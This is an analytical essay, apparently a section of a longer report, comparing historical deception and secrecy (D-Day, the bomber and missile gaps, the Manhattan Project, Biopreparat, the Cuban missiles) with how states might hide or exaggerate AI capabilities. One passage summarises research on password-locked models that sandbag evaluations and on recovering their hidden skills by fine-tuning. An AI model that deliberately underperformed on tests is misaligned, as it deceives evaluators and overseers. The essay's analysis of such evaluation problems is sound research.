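Germany also had few pictures of England. When its aircraft photographed Dover and Folkestone in May 1944, analysts had to compare the results with photographs from July 1943. Strangeways thought dummy tanks a waste of effort because the Germans were so unlikely to see them. On the night of the invasion, no German ship, aircraft or radar set detected the approaching fleet, according to HistoryNet. Commercial satellites would make such gaps in surveillance unlikely today.

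Wartime censorship closed most of the remaining channels. By April 18, Foreign Armies West had noticed that Britain was restricting the mail and travel of foreign diplomats, and took this as a sign that the invasion was near. The British press and radio helped spread the false story by reporting staged royal visits and broadcasting football scores and wedding announcements for troops who did not exist.

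The Allied command could make everyone follow the same story. Strangeways and the planners at Eisenhower's headquarters argued for weeks over who was in charge, but Montgomery's backing settled the dispute. Even the bombers followed the plan, attacking two radar stations outside the invasion area for every one inside it.

Finally, the deception did not have to last long. The Allied chiefs approved the plan on February 18, and the Germans stopped expecting a second landing a little over five months later. Each week without an attack on Calais had made one less believable. On July 20 Field Marshal Kluge, who had replaced Rundstedt, concluded that too many German troops were standing on quiet fronts instead of fighting in Normandy.

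## Hiding or exaggerating what AI systems can do

A German aircraft flying low over Kent could have found Patton's camps mostly empty, but a photograph of a data center doesn't show how good the models inside it are. An AI model is software that fits on a few disks. Outsiders learn what it can do by using it, seeing its effects, or hearing from someone who has used it.

### What a released model proves

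Testing a released model establishes a minimum for what its developer can do. If a Chinese model finds a flaw in a piece of software, China has at least one system that can find such flaws. If the model fails, the testers learn much less, because they may have used it badly or the developer may have a better one.

The US government's tests of Chinese models are limited to published models. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks. NIST has since found that Zhipu had the most capable downloadable model for cyber operations. The House Homeland Security Committee adds that Chinese models can behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect."

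Estimates of how far China lags behind the United States mostly rest on released models too. A 2026 CNAS report, which 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026) presents in Chinese translation, puts the lag at 3 to 12 months. According to the report, leading Chinese models solve about 50 to 56% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, 5 to 10 points behind the American models in the comparison. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) put the lag at up to nine months. The percentage gap can shrink while the lag in months grows, because scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test.

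None of these figures allows for the time that developers keep a model to themselves. Suppose that Chinese developers hold a model for $h_C$ months before release, American developers hold theirs for $h_A$ months, and released Chinese models trail released American ones by $G$ months. The true lag is then

$$L = G - h_C + h_A.$$

Suppose Chinese models have a measured lag of seven months behind American ones, and American developers wait two months before releasing their models. Chinese developers are then nine months behind if they release their models immediately, and five months behind if they wait four months. They would be secretly ahead only if they held their best models for more than nine months.

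That would be expensive for a company because its users would go to competitors. The House Homeland Security Committee also believes that Beijing promotes free downloadable models to make other countries dependent on them. A state pursuing that strategy wants its public models to be good, which makes them a better guide to its private ones. A military laboratory with no customers could keep a model private for years at no commercial cost.

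### Weaker versions and missing papers

A state could also release a model that performs worse than it can. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that models can be trained to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge unless the prompt contains a password, while mostly keeping their general abilities. But *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt et al., 2024) found that retraining such a model on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden ability. A suspicious rival could therefore often uncover a skill hidden in a downloadable model by retraining it. Testers who can reach a model only through its developer's servers have fewer ways to check for hidden skills.

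Publishing less is an easier way to hide progress. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it omitted the model's size, hardware and training compute from the technical report, citing competition and safety. If most leading developers withhold such details for commercial reasons, one more laboratory doing so is weak evidence of a covert project. It would be stronger evidence if the laboratory had always published its methods, as DeepSeek had.

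An accurate measurement can mislead if it covers only part of a model's training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes an example in figures that Anthropic published in December. Three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on the index, compared with 149 for o3. The index scores came from different test setups, so the comparison is rough. Still, a government that truthfully reported only its pretraining results could make fast progress look like none.

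### Secret work in a known data center

In the earlier climate center example, the rival knew how many chips the site had but not what they were used for. Anthropic has proposed that developers publish how they allocate their compute and let outside evaluators check. This is necessary because overhead imagery can't show how compute is allocated.

The less compute a strong model takes, the less of a known site a secret project would need. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimated the company's training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

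In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the outside forecaster Vladimir Nesov cut his estimate of the compute for one family of Claude models within a day, from about 50,000 H100s' worth to about 25,000. He had worked backwards from prices and likely profit margins, which required guessing how efficiently Anthropic used its chips.

An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, $N$ of them need

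$$\text{days} = \frac{10^{26}}{N \times 4 \times 10^{14} \times 86{,}400}$$

to perform $10^{26}$ operations. For 100,000 chips this is 29 days, for 25,000 it is 116, and for 10,000 it is 289. At the climate center, the third of the 100,000 machines doing secret work could complete such a run in about three months. The building's power use would not have to change.

Another participant in the discussion concluded that covert projects are easier than the AI Futures Project had assumed. This seems right for training a single model, but Anthropic's statement covers most of its 2026 models and not necessarily the largest, which Nesov thinks may have taken three times as much compute. A final training run also comes after many experiments, and McCandlish still considers compute an important basis for research. A covert project that copied published methods would need far less compute than one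 that had to discover its own.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had made the discoveries "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the US government. American officials therefore knew about an important AI capability before the public did, but it is unclear for how long, because the companies are withholding the exact dates, their methods and the names of the algorithms.

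The public could not have discovered this by testing released models, but it did get a warning three days earlier, on December 2, when the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes the agency as saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems "currently in use."

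The urging alone would have been a weak clue, far less informative than the sentence about discoveries. Otto (2026) points out in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that a rule requiring the new cryptography in national security purchases was due to take effect 30 days later. An executive order had also moved the federal deadline for the whole transition from 2035 to 2030. If the NSA had a 90% chance of issuing such an advisory when it knew of a secret discovery, and a 60% chance when it did not, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.5.

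Even so, many readers connected the advisory with the wrong discovery. On November 30 Anthropic had published a theoretical attack, found by unreleased models, on two of the post-quantum standards. Otto's report on the day of the advisory linked the two events. Anthropic's paper worked as a cover story, though nothing suggests that anyone meant it to. With it, readers could explain why the NSA was talking about AI and cryptography that week without supposing there was a second discovery.

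The NSA's advice gave a reason to doubt this explanation. The paper had slightly weakened confidence in the *new* standards, but the NSA was telling people to adopt them faster. That makes little sense as a response to the paper, but it would if somebody had found a problem with the *old* algorithms. The phrase "currently in use" could refer to either, because the new standards are in use as well. According to Martin, post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic.

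On December 3 Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed to journalists that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's paper. His agency had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. *Все обсуждали Anthropic, а спецслужбы молчали о другом* (Antipov, 2026) had reported this to Russian readers by the morning of December 5, hours before the companies spoke.

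A joint statement by three American agencies found no "immediate and widespread threat," while a separate NSA notice called the discoveries "a significant threat." The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe the companies' statement as an attempt to calm things down after a chaotic week. The confusing official messages look more like poor coordination than deception. However, the companies and the government did practice denial, and openly said that they had consulted on "what to disclose and when."

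The case also shows why some capabilities are hard to keep secret. A government that learns its own codes are weak has to tell thousands of operators and suppliers to replace them. If it explains why, rivals find out, but without a reason the operators and suppliers may not hurry. Because quantum deadlines already existed, the agencies could have avoided this problem by mentioning only quantum computers, which would have given outsiders little reason to suspect a discovery. A government would not face the same choice over an attack capability that exposed no weakness in its own systems.

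Rivals still don't know which algorithms are affected, but they know there is something to find, which is a good reason to start looking. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

Exaggeration has a better-documented history. The Soviet Union exaggerated its bomber and missile forces in the 1950s. In July 1955, Western officials at an air show near Moscow saw what seemed to be many of the new M-4 "Bison" jet bombers. In a widely repeated account, ten flew past, circled out of sight and returned with eight more, so observers counted 28 aircraft when there were only 18.

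The flypast's ten extra aircraft cannot explain the whole error. American estimates from 1955 and 1956 projected 600 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers by about 1960. Analysts had to assume how fast Soviet factories would build the bombers, and they relied partly on the factories' floor space and on American experience. They also expected the Soviet Union to want a large bomber force, as the United States did. Instead, it put its effort into missiles and never had more than about 200 heavy bombers in those years.

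American U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956. *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992), the CIA's history of the program, recounts that their photographs of nine long-range bomber bases showed no Bison bombers, although the US Air Force believed almost 100 were in service. Estimates of the Bison force fell over the next few years.

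By then Americans were worrying about missiles. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Both were real achievements, but Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, then claimed much more. In November 1959 he spoke of a factory that had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year, and he later boasted that the country was turning out missiles like sausages. His son Sergei recalled asking how he could say this when the country had only two or three, and Khrushchev replying that the important thing was that the Americans believed it.

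American intelligence had few figures of its own, though it did not simply repeat his. In 1958 it thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. In September 1961 it reduced its estimate of the launchers then in place to between 10 and 25. The one operational base actually had about four.

The new evidence came mainly from Corona, the first American photographic satellites, which began returning film in August 1960. The U-2 had found no missile bases either, but it had covered only a small part of the country. The significance of finding nothing depends on how much one has searched. If $n$ bases are scattered independently, and photographs cover a fraction $f$ of the places where they could be, the chance of missing them all is

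$$(1-f)^n.$$

If there are ten bases and photographs cover 10% of the search area, the chance of missing all ten is 35%, so finding none is weak evidence that none exist. With 50% coverage, the chance is 0.1%. The early Soviet missiles were so large that they needed railways, which narrowed the search further.

Satellites could not correct an exaggerated AI capability in this way. Analysts can list the places where a missile base might be and check them, but they cannot do this for an unreleased model, and finding the data center would not show whether the model was any good. A government that exaggerated would instead face demands for a demonstration. It could refuse on grounds of secrecy, as Khrushchev did, and a rival would then have to judge whether the claim was plausible from the government's chips, researchers and released models.

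The exaggeration also hurt the Soviet Union. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the supposed missile gap, and the United States went on to build about 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In October 1961, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric publicly described American nuclear superiority. Khrushchev's bluff had helped encourage a buildup he could not match, and it no longer frightened anyone. Some historians think this was one reason he sent missiles to Cuba the following year.

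### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In January 2025, the training cost reported by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek caused a similar shock, although the figure was probably accurate. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) stated that training the V3 model took 2.788 million hours of processing on Nvidia H800 chips, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The paper stated that this covered only the final training, not earlier research and experiments.

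The figure attracted much wider attention after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Many people took $5.6 million to be the cost of R1, or even of everything DeepSeek had done, and compared it with the billions that American companies were spending. On January 27 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, partly because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips.

Outsiders can check roughly whether the number of hours is plausible. Training a model takes about six operations for each active parameter (each adjustable number that the model uses at a time) and each token, or fragment of text. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek says it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

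$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}.$$

Pretraining took 2.664 million of the reported chip-hours, so each chip performed about $3.4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second. That is around a third of the chip's peak at standard precision, which is achievable. Anyone can check the number of parameters because the model is public, but the number of tokens is known only from DeepSeek's own account.

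The disputes were mainly about what the company had left out. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, said in a television interview that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s that it could not talk about because of export controls. He offered no evidence. The research firm SemiAnalysis, in *DeepSeek Debates* (2025), also estimated about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, but these included models that Nvidia had designed to be legal to sell in China. The three main figures measure different things:

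| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $294,000 | The extra training that turned V3 into R1, as DeepSeek reported in September 2025 |
| $5.6 million | Renting chips for V3's final training |
| About $1.6 billion | SemiAnalysis's estimate of what DeepSeek's servers cost to buy |

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disputed the comparison more than the number. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he wrote that his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that DeepSeek's result was roughly in line with the normal fall in costs. Amodei had an interest in this reading, since he runs a competitor and was arguing for stricter export controls. His figure was consistent with what Anthropic said about its next model, though. About a month later, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quoted a note in which Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes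 about AI, said the company had told him that Sonnet 3.7 also cost a few tens of millions. V3 was perhaps five or ten times cheaper to train than a similar American model, while the popular comparison had made it look hundreds of times cheaper.

DeepSeek disclosed what its figure excluded, and the people who misunderstood it had not read the paper or had ignored the disclosure. The episode can therefore be explained without any intent to deceive, but it shows how a deceiver could succeed without lying. An accurate but narrowly defined figure led many people to a false conclusion, and the correction attracted less notice than the figure. That result could have pleased a Chinese official who wanted Americans to think export controls were useless, even if the official had done nothing to cause it.

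### Which channels a state controls

Before D-Day the Allies controlled Germany's agents in Britain, read Germany's replies to them and censored the press. No government has that much control over what others learn about its AI. It can decide what its ministers say, what its own laboratories publish and, to some extent, what its companies release. China can also direct the state-run China Daily. But a government cannot control foreign testers, chip suppliers' records or overseas customers, and employees may reveal what they know.

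The American government has less control over what others learn about American AI. In the cryptography case, it depended on two private companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreeing to keep quiet. They had reasons to cooperate, but they also publish data about their progress when it suits them, as Kaplan did. To give a false account of American AI, the government would need the consent of several competing companies, or would have to deceive them too.

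Feedback on whether a deception is working is easier to get than it was in 1944, because American analysts publish many of their estimates. The CNAS report is available in Chinese, with an introduction that warns readers to treat it critically. Chinese officials would still need better sources to find out whether the president believes the report.

The belief that China lags is an obvious one for a deceiver to reinforce. Many Americans already think that China is short of chips and that much of its progress depends on American models. If China wanted to understate its strength, then under Magruder's principle it would release models that fit these beliefs and let its companies complain about chip shortages. But the complaints would look the same if they were true, and there is good independent evidence that Chinese developers are short of chips.

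A second belief, that the strongest models require the largest data centers, may be more dangerous because it shapes how analysts search. Those who hold it will look for large data centers. Kaplan's disclosure should weaken this belief, but outsiders had no way to correct it until Anthropic chose to publish.

### When ambiguity pays

A state may prefer to leave its rivals unsure rather than persuade them of anything. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), by Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, examines when this helps. In the model, a small power may or may not have developed weapons of mass destruction, and it can refuse inspections. A big power must decide whether to attack without knowing if the weapons exist. Baliga and Sjöström find that ambiguity can substitute for weapons. If doubt alone sometimes deters an attack, the small power has less reason to acquire them, so fewer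 get built. The drawback is that the big power sometimes attacks a country that has none, as happened in Iraq in 2003.

A simplified version shows the reasoning. Suppose that the big power gains $g$ by attacking an unarmed country and loses $\ell$ by attacking an armed one, and that it thinks the country is armed with probability $p$. Attacking pays on average if

$$(1-p)g > p\ell, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{g}{g+\ell}.$$

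With $g = 1$ and $\ell = 3$, the threshold is 25%. An unarmed country that lets inspectors in will be attacked. If it refuses, and the big power thinks there is a one in three chance that it is armed, the country is safe because that chance is above the threshold.

That safety can't last if the country is free to choose whether to arm. If doubt alone is enough to prevent any attack, the country will save money by not arming, and the big power will realize this and stop being deterred. The only stable result is that the country arms with a probability of 25% and the big power attacks just often enough to make arming worth considering. Three-quarters of its attacks then hit an unarmed country. With full inspections, by contrast, every country that would rather build weapons than be attacked would build them.

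Khrushchev's claims fit this model, since he was weak and wanted the Americans to think he was strong. The model fits AI only if a powerful system deters attack. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state that is still working towards dominance to invite attack instead, because rivals would sabotage the project before it could succeed. Suppose the rival gains $v$ from stopping a real project and loses $c$ by attempting sabotage. In that case, it sabotages the project if $pv > c$, which means $p$ has to be high enough. With $v = 10$ and $c = 2$, it does so when $p$ is above 20%.

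Who gains from being vague about AI progress depends on whether capability deters rivals or provokes them. If it deters them, vagueness protects a weak state that they might otherwise attack. If it provokes them, vagueness protects a strong state as long as their suspicions stay below the point at which they would act. It also endangers a weak state, which would want to prove that it had nothing to hide.

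In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a state without weapons could prove it has none by admitting inspectors. Proving the absence of an AI capability is harder. Inspectors could count a country's known chips and test its known models, but they could miss hidden ones. 25,000 H100s are enough to train a strong model in four months, and the finished model would fit on drives in a briefcase.

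## Keeping a large program secret for years

A model that fits in a briefcase is easy to hide from inspectors, but the people who trained it know it exists, and so do some of those who supplied the chips or checked the results. India's engineers had to keep their secret for 52 days and the Allied planners for about five months, but a covert AI project might have to keep one for years. The United States tried to keep its atomic bomb program secret, and the Soviet Union tried to hide its biological weapons program and, for a shorter time, its missiles in Cuba. Each effort involved tens of thousands of people, and historians know a good deal about how each secret got out.

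### The atomic bomb project

The United States built the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project, which began in 1942. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) cites a once-secret personnel report showing that contractors employed 125,310 people at the peak in June 1944. The total over the whole project was much higher because workers kept leaving and being replaced. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, construction crews turned over at an average of 20% a month. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people worked on the project before August 1945, or roughly one American in 250.

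Most Manhattan Project workers could not have given the secret away because they did not know what they were making. The army split the work into compartments, so that people learned only what their own jobs required. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bomb, had a couple of thousand people at most.

Information still leaked from the Manhattan Project. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) summarizes the project's official history, which records more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorized people and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943, several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium 235. Investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from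 a Bible college in Chicago.

The government also relied on newspapers to cooperate. In June 1943, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, the Office of Censorship asked editors not to mention atomic energy or fission, though the request also alerted every editor that the subject mattered. In March 1944 (the date Wellerstein gave in a WQXR interview), a *Cleveland Press* reporter who had stumbled on Los Alamos published its name and location and identified its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer.

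Germany does not seem to have noticed the American atomic bomb program. After the German surrender, the British interned leading German physicists in a house with hidden microphones. When the BBC announced the bombing of Hiroshima, Werner Heisenberg, the most eminent of them, at first refused to believe the bomb was atomic. The historian David Holloway tells the story in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

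The Soviet Union, by contrast, had a warning before the Manhattan Project began. In October 1941 it obtained a secret British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. The source was almost certainly John Cairncross, a British official who spied for Moscow. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, later supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Shortly before the first test, Soviet intelligence reported that it would take place on July 10, 1945, with a force of five kilotons. The test took place on July 16, and the explosion was several times as powerful.

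Soviet leaders made little use of this knowledge during the war. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that the reports from Britain were too good and might be a trap. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, read the reports but couldn't tell most of his colleagues where his ideas came from. In early 1945 his project had about 1,000 people, perhaps fewer. Stalin made it a crash program only in August, two weeks after Hiroshima. The spies had told Stalin what the Americans were building and roughly when it would be ready. But Holloway has found no document showing that Stalin knew of the plan to use the bomb on Japan, and thinks the attack surprised him.

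### What Flyorov noticed in the library

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov worked out without help from spies that there was an American project. He had helped to discover a form of nuclear fission in 1940, and he later searched American journals for new work on the subject. He found none and concluded that the Americans had made their research secret. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet program.

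The physicists were partly responsible for the silence. In the spring of 1939, a group of them tried to restrict publication on chain reactions, as Physics Today's *Scientists with a secret* recounts. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in the United States, wrote to a rival group in Paris that he believed was working on fission. The voluntary censorship took more than a year to become fairly complete. It hid the details of the physicists' work, but the sudden lack of papers was itself a sign of that work.

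Flyorov was right, but his evidence was weaker than it sounds in most retellings. Soviet nuclear research had also stopped in 1941, because most physicists had moved to other war work. American physicists might have done the same. Suppose a secret bomb project would certainly have stopped the papers, and a general move to other war work would have had a 50% chance of stopping them. The likelihood ratio is then only 2. If Flyorov had first thought the two explanations equally likely, he should have ended up 67% sure of a bomb project.

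It is also unclear how much the letter achieved. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist whose calculations had helped start the British project, doubted in The New York Review of Books that the letter alone would have been enough. Moscow already had the stolen British report and some intelligence about German work. Flyorov's inference was useful mainly because it did not depend on the spies whom Beria distrusted. He had drawn it from the absence of papers in American journals, which a fake report fed to a Soviet agent in London could not have caused.

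### A weapons program inside a drug industry

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing biological weapons. In 1973 and 1974 its leaders set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian biotechnology and pharmaceutical organization, to develop and produce these weapons. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) reports that Biopreparat had 52 sites and probably at least 50,000 employees at its height. Civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site. The Ministry of Defense had perhaps another 15,000 people in its own biological weapons laboratories.

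Other counts are lower, partly because they cover different institutions. Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director later known as Ken Alibek, told the US Congress that he was responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities. By any of these counts, this was one of the largest secret programs of the Cold War.

Biopreparat's cover worked because its equipment had legitimate uses. A factory that grows bacteria for vaccines needs much of the same machinery as one that grows them for weapons, so a satellite photograph of a Biopreparat site would have been roughly consistent with the cover story. Iraq made use of the same overlap in 1988, when it equipped its anthrax and botulinum toxin factory at Al-Hakam partly from nominally civilian plants, including vaccine plants.

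The same story helped Biopreparat recruit. In 1974 the defense ministry offered the chemist Vladimir Pasechnik a laboratory with an unlimited budget and 400 of the best scientists, supposedly so that Soviet biology could compete with the West. He realized that he was working on weapons only after the laboratory was running, according to The Guardian (2001). By then he was running part of the program and had much more to lose by objecting.

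Pasechnik defected in October 1989. He revealed that the program was ten times as large as American or British intelligence had estimated, the Federation of American Scientists reports. His account did not settle the matter on its own. A secret Anglo-American team visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and Alibek defected in the autumn of 1992. Alibek's evidence helped make the two governments certain enough to challenge Russia openly, which they were still doing in 1993.

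Western governments did little to test Biopreparat's cover, though. After President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969, they closed intelligence desks and moved their experts to other work. Davis blames what he calls "nuclear blindness", the belief that only the size of the explosion matters. In 1979 anthrax escaped in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, yet a senior British official still described the biological threat as nebulous. The cover might not have lasted 16 years against a rival that looked harder.

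Parts of the secret have lasted much longer. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, notes that almost everything outsiders know comes from the program's civilian side. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know about top-level decisions. The original documents remain classified, and none of the military officers who ran the program has spoken about it except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had violated the convention, but Russian officials later resumed denying it.

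### Missiles for Cuba

In the spring of 1962 Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, within range of much of the United States. The General Staff gave the initial planning to five officers. A colonel with good handwriting wrote out the proposal so that no typist would see it, and officials carried every message by hand. The Soviets then moved about 41,900 people across the Atlantic, four times as many as American intelligence estimated, according to Hansen's *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002).

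The planners named the operation Anadyr, after a river in the far northeast of Russia, and issued skis and fleece-lined coats to many of the units. They told missile engineers that their destination was an Arctic island. Ships' captains received sealed envelopes that they could open only at a set point in the Atlantic. Tractors and harvesters stood on deck while the soldiers stayed below, where the temperature reached 120 degrees Fahrenheit.

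Many Cubans saw the missiles after they arrived in September. The vehicles carrying them knocked down telephone poles and mailboxes as they turned through small towns. But the CIA's office in Florida was already sorting through many exaggerated and imaginary reports from refugees, and analysts found it easy to dismiss the true ones as well. A former Cuban intelligence officer claims that Havana encouraged this by passing accurate information to exile groups that the CIA did not trust and by releasing some 17,000 intercepted letters that mentioned Soviet troops or missiles. Hansen warns that this was the only published account by a former Cuban intelligence officer.

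On October 14 an American U-2 took 928 photographs in six minutes and found the first missile site. Yesin (2013), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, explains that the crews had to arrange their equipment in a straight line to raise the missiles. CIA analysts recognized the pattern from earlier photographs of sites in the Soviet Union. By October 27 the Americans had found five of the six missile units.

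The secrecy that protected the voyage also helped expose the missile sites. Yesin, who served in Cuba as a young missile officer, points out that none of the planners was a missile specialist. They sent camouflage nets made for coniferous forests, which the crews had to use among palm trees 10 to 20 meters apart. Heitchue (2022) gives a simpler reason: the Soviet army did not camouflage its missiles at home, so nobody thought much about doing so in Cuba. In either case, a missile specialist could have warned the planners, but they did not consult one.

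On October 18 Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, assured Kennedy that Soviet aid to Cuba was defensive, although Kennedy already had photographs of the missiles. Kennedy announced the discovery on October 22 and imposed a naval blockade. On October 28 Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

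The Cubans had proposed announcing the deployment in advance to avoid an American overreaction, but Khrushchev refused. He intended to reveal it himself in November, when the missiles would be ready. Yesin thinks Khrushchev had no choice, because the US Navy would have stopped the ships if Washington had known what they carried. If so, secrecy got the missiles to Cuba, but it also meant Kennedy learned of them before they were ready and after repeated Soviet denials.

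### Which secrets lasted

| Program | People | Time hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 125,000 at its peak | Three years from Germany; never fully from the Soviet Union | Spies and missing research papers |
| Biopreparat | 32,000 to 50,000 | About 16 years | Two defectors |
| Anadyr | 41,900 | About five months | Aerial photographs |

The Manhattan Project and Biopreparat lost their secrets mainly through people who understood the work. Photographs exposed Anadyr because missile launchers were easy to recognize once they were out of their crates. Biopreparat's cover lasted the longest of the three because its buildings could have made medicines. The cover of the Soviet command bunkers outside Moscow lasted even longer because they looked like research sites. Data centers are more like Biopreparat's factories than like missile launchers, since the same chips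 can serve ordinary customers and a secret military project.

Large numbers alone do not doom a secret. Suppose that $n$ people know it, and that each gives it away at an average rate of $r$ per year, independently of the others. The chance that it survives for $t$ years is

$$P = e^{-rnt}.$$

Los Alamos had about 2,000 people for about two and a half years, or 5,000 person-years. At least two of them, Fuchs and the machinist David Greenglass, spied for the Soviet Union, which is one spy per 2,500 person-years. Biopreparat's 50,000 employees worked perhaps 750,000 person-years before the first major defection. Even if only a tenth of them knew enough to matter, that is one defection per 75,000 person-years.

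An AI project with 1,000 insiders would have a 14% chance of staying secret for five years if they leaked at the Los Alamos rate, and a 94% chance at the Biopreparat rate. These figures are very rough because they rest on two spies and one defector, and either program may have had others who were never identified. But the gap is so wide that the insiders' motives and opportunities must matter more than their number. Fuchs and Greenglass sympathized with the Soviet Union and could pass on information without leaving the country, while a Soviet scientist who wanted to expose Biopreparat had to get out first.

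Programs that nobody discovered can't be in the sample, so the known cases probably exaggerate how often large secrets fail. A historian who had compiled such a list in 1988 would have recorded the Soviet biological program at about a tenth of its real size. A smaller bias works in the other direction, because a program that rivals expose in its first month seldom becomes a famous secret. Nobody knows how many undiscovered programs there are, so no number of known cases can give a reliable failure rate.

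### Who knows about an AI program

The number of people who could expose an AI program depends on what it is hiding. Builders, electricity companies and chip suppliers can reveal that a large site exists and roughly how big it is. They may not know what the chips are for, just as most workers at Hanford did not know they were helping to make a bomb. The people who test a model know its abilities, and sometimes outsiders do too. At least two companies and two governments knew of the cryptographic discoveries of December 2026 before the public did. The program's ultimate purpose may be known only to a few officials, as Vajpayee's decision to test nuclear weapons was.

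Automation could reduce these numbers, because AI systems do not go to conferences or change employers. If the project in the example needed only 100 insiders instead of 1,000, its chance of staying secret for five years at the Los Alamos rate would rise from 14% to 82%. But each remaining insider would know more, so a single defector could do more damage.

An insider could also take the model itself. Soviet scientists had to check everything in Fuchs's description of the bomb because they couldn't be sure it was reliable. A government that obtained a copy of a model could run it and see what it did, which would address Beria's worry about planted information better than any document could.

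*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective at checking compliance. They can help verify claims about models and development practices as well as chips, including where satellite images are not useful. Historical cases suggest some limits. Interviews with Hanford's construction workers would have revealed a huge secret plant, but not that it was for a bomb, and no senior Biopreparat scientist defected to the West for 16 years. Interviews are most useful if inspectors can choose whom to question and can protect the people who answer.

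American AI researchers can criticize their employers in public. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left, calling the company's culture "broken". The complaints were about the companies' conduct, and a rival government would have learned little from them about unreleased models.

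Employees also faced pressure to keep quiet that same autumn. On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. The Associated Press reported that the three feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI said that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Whichever account is right, employees at other laboratories now know that talking to outsiders about sensitive work can get them fired.

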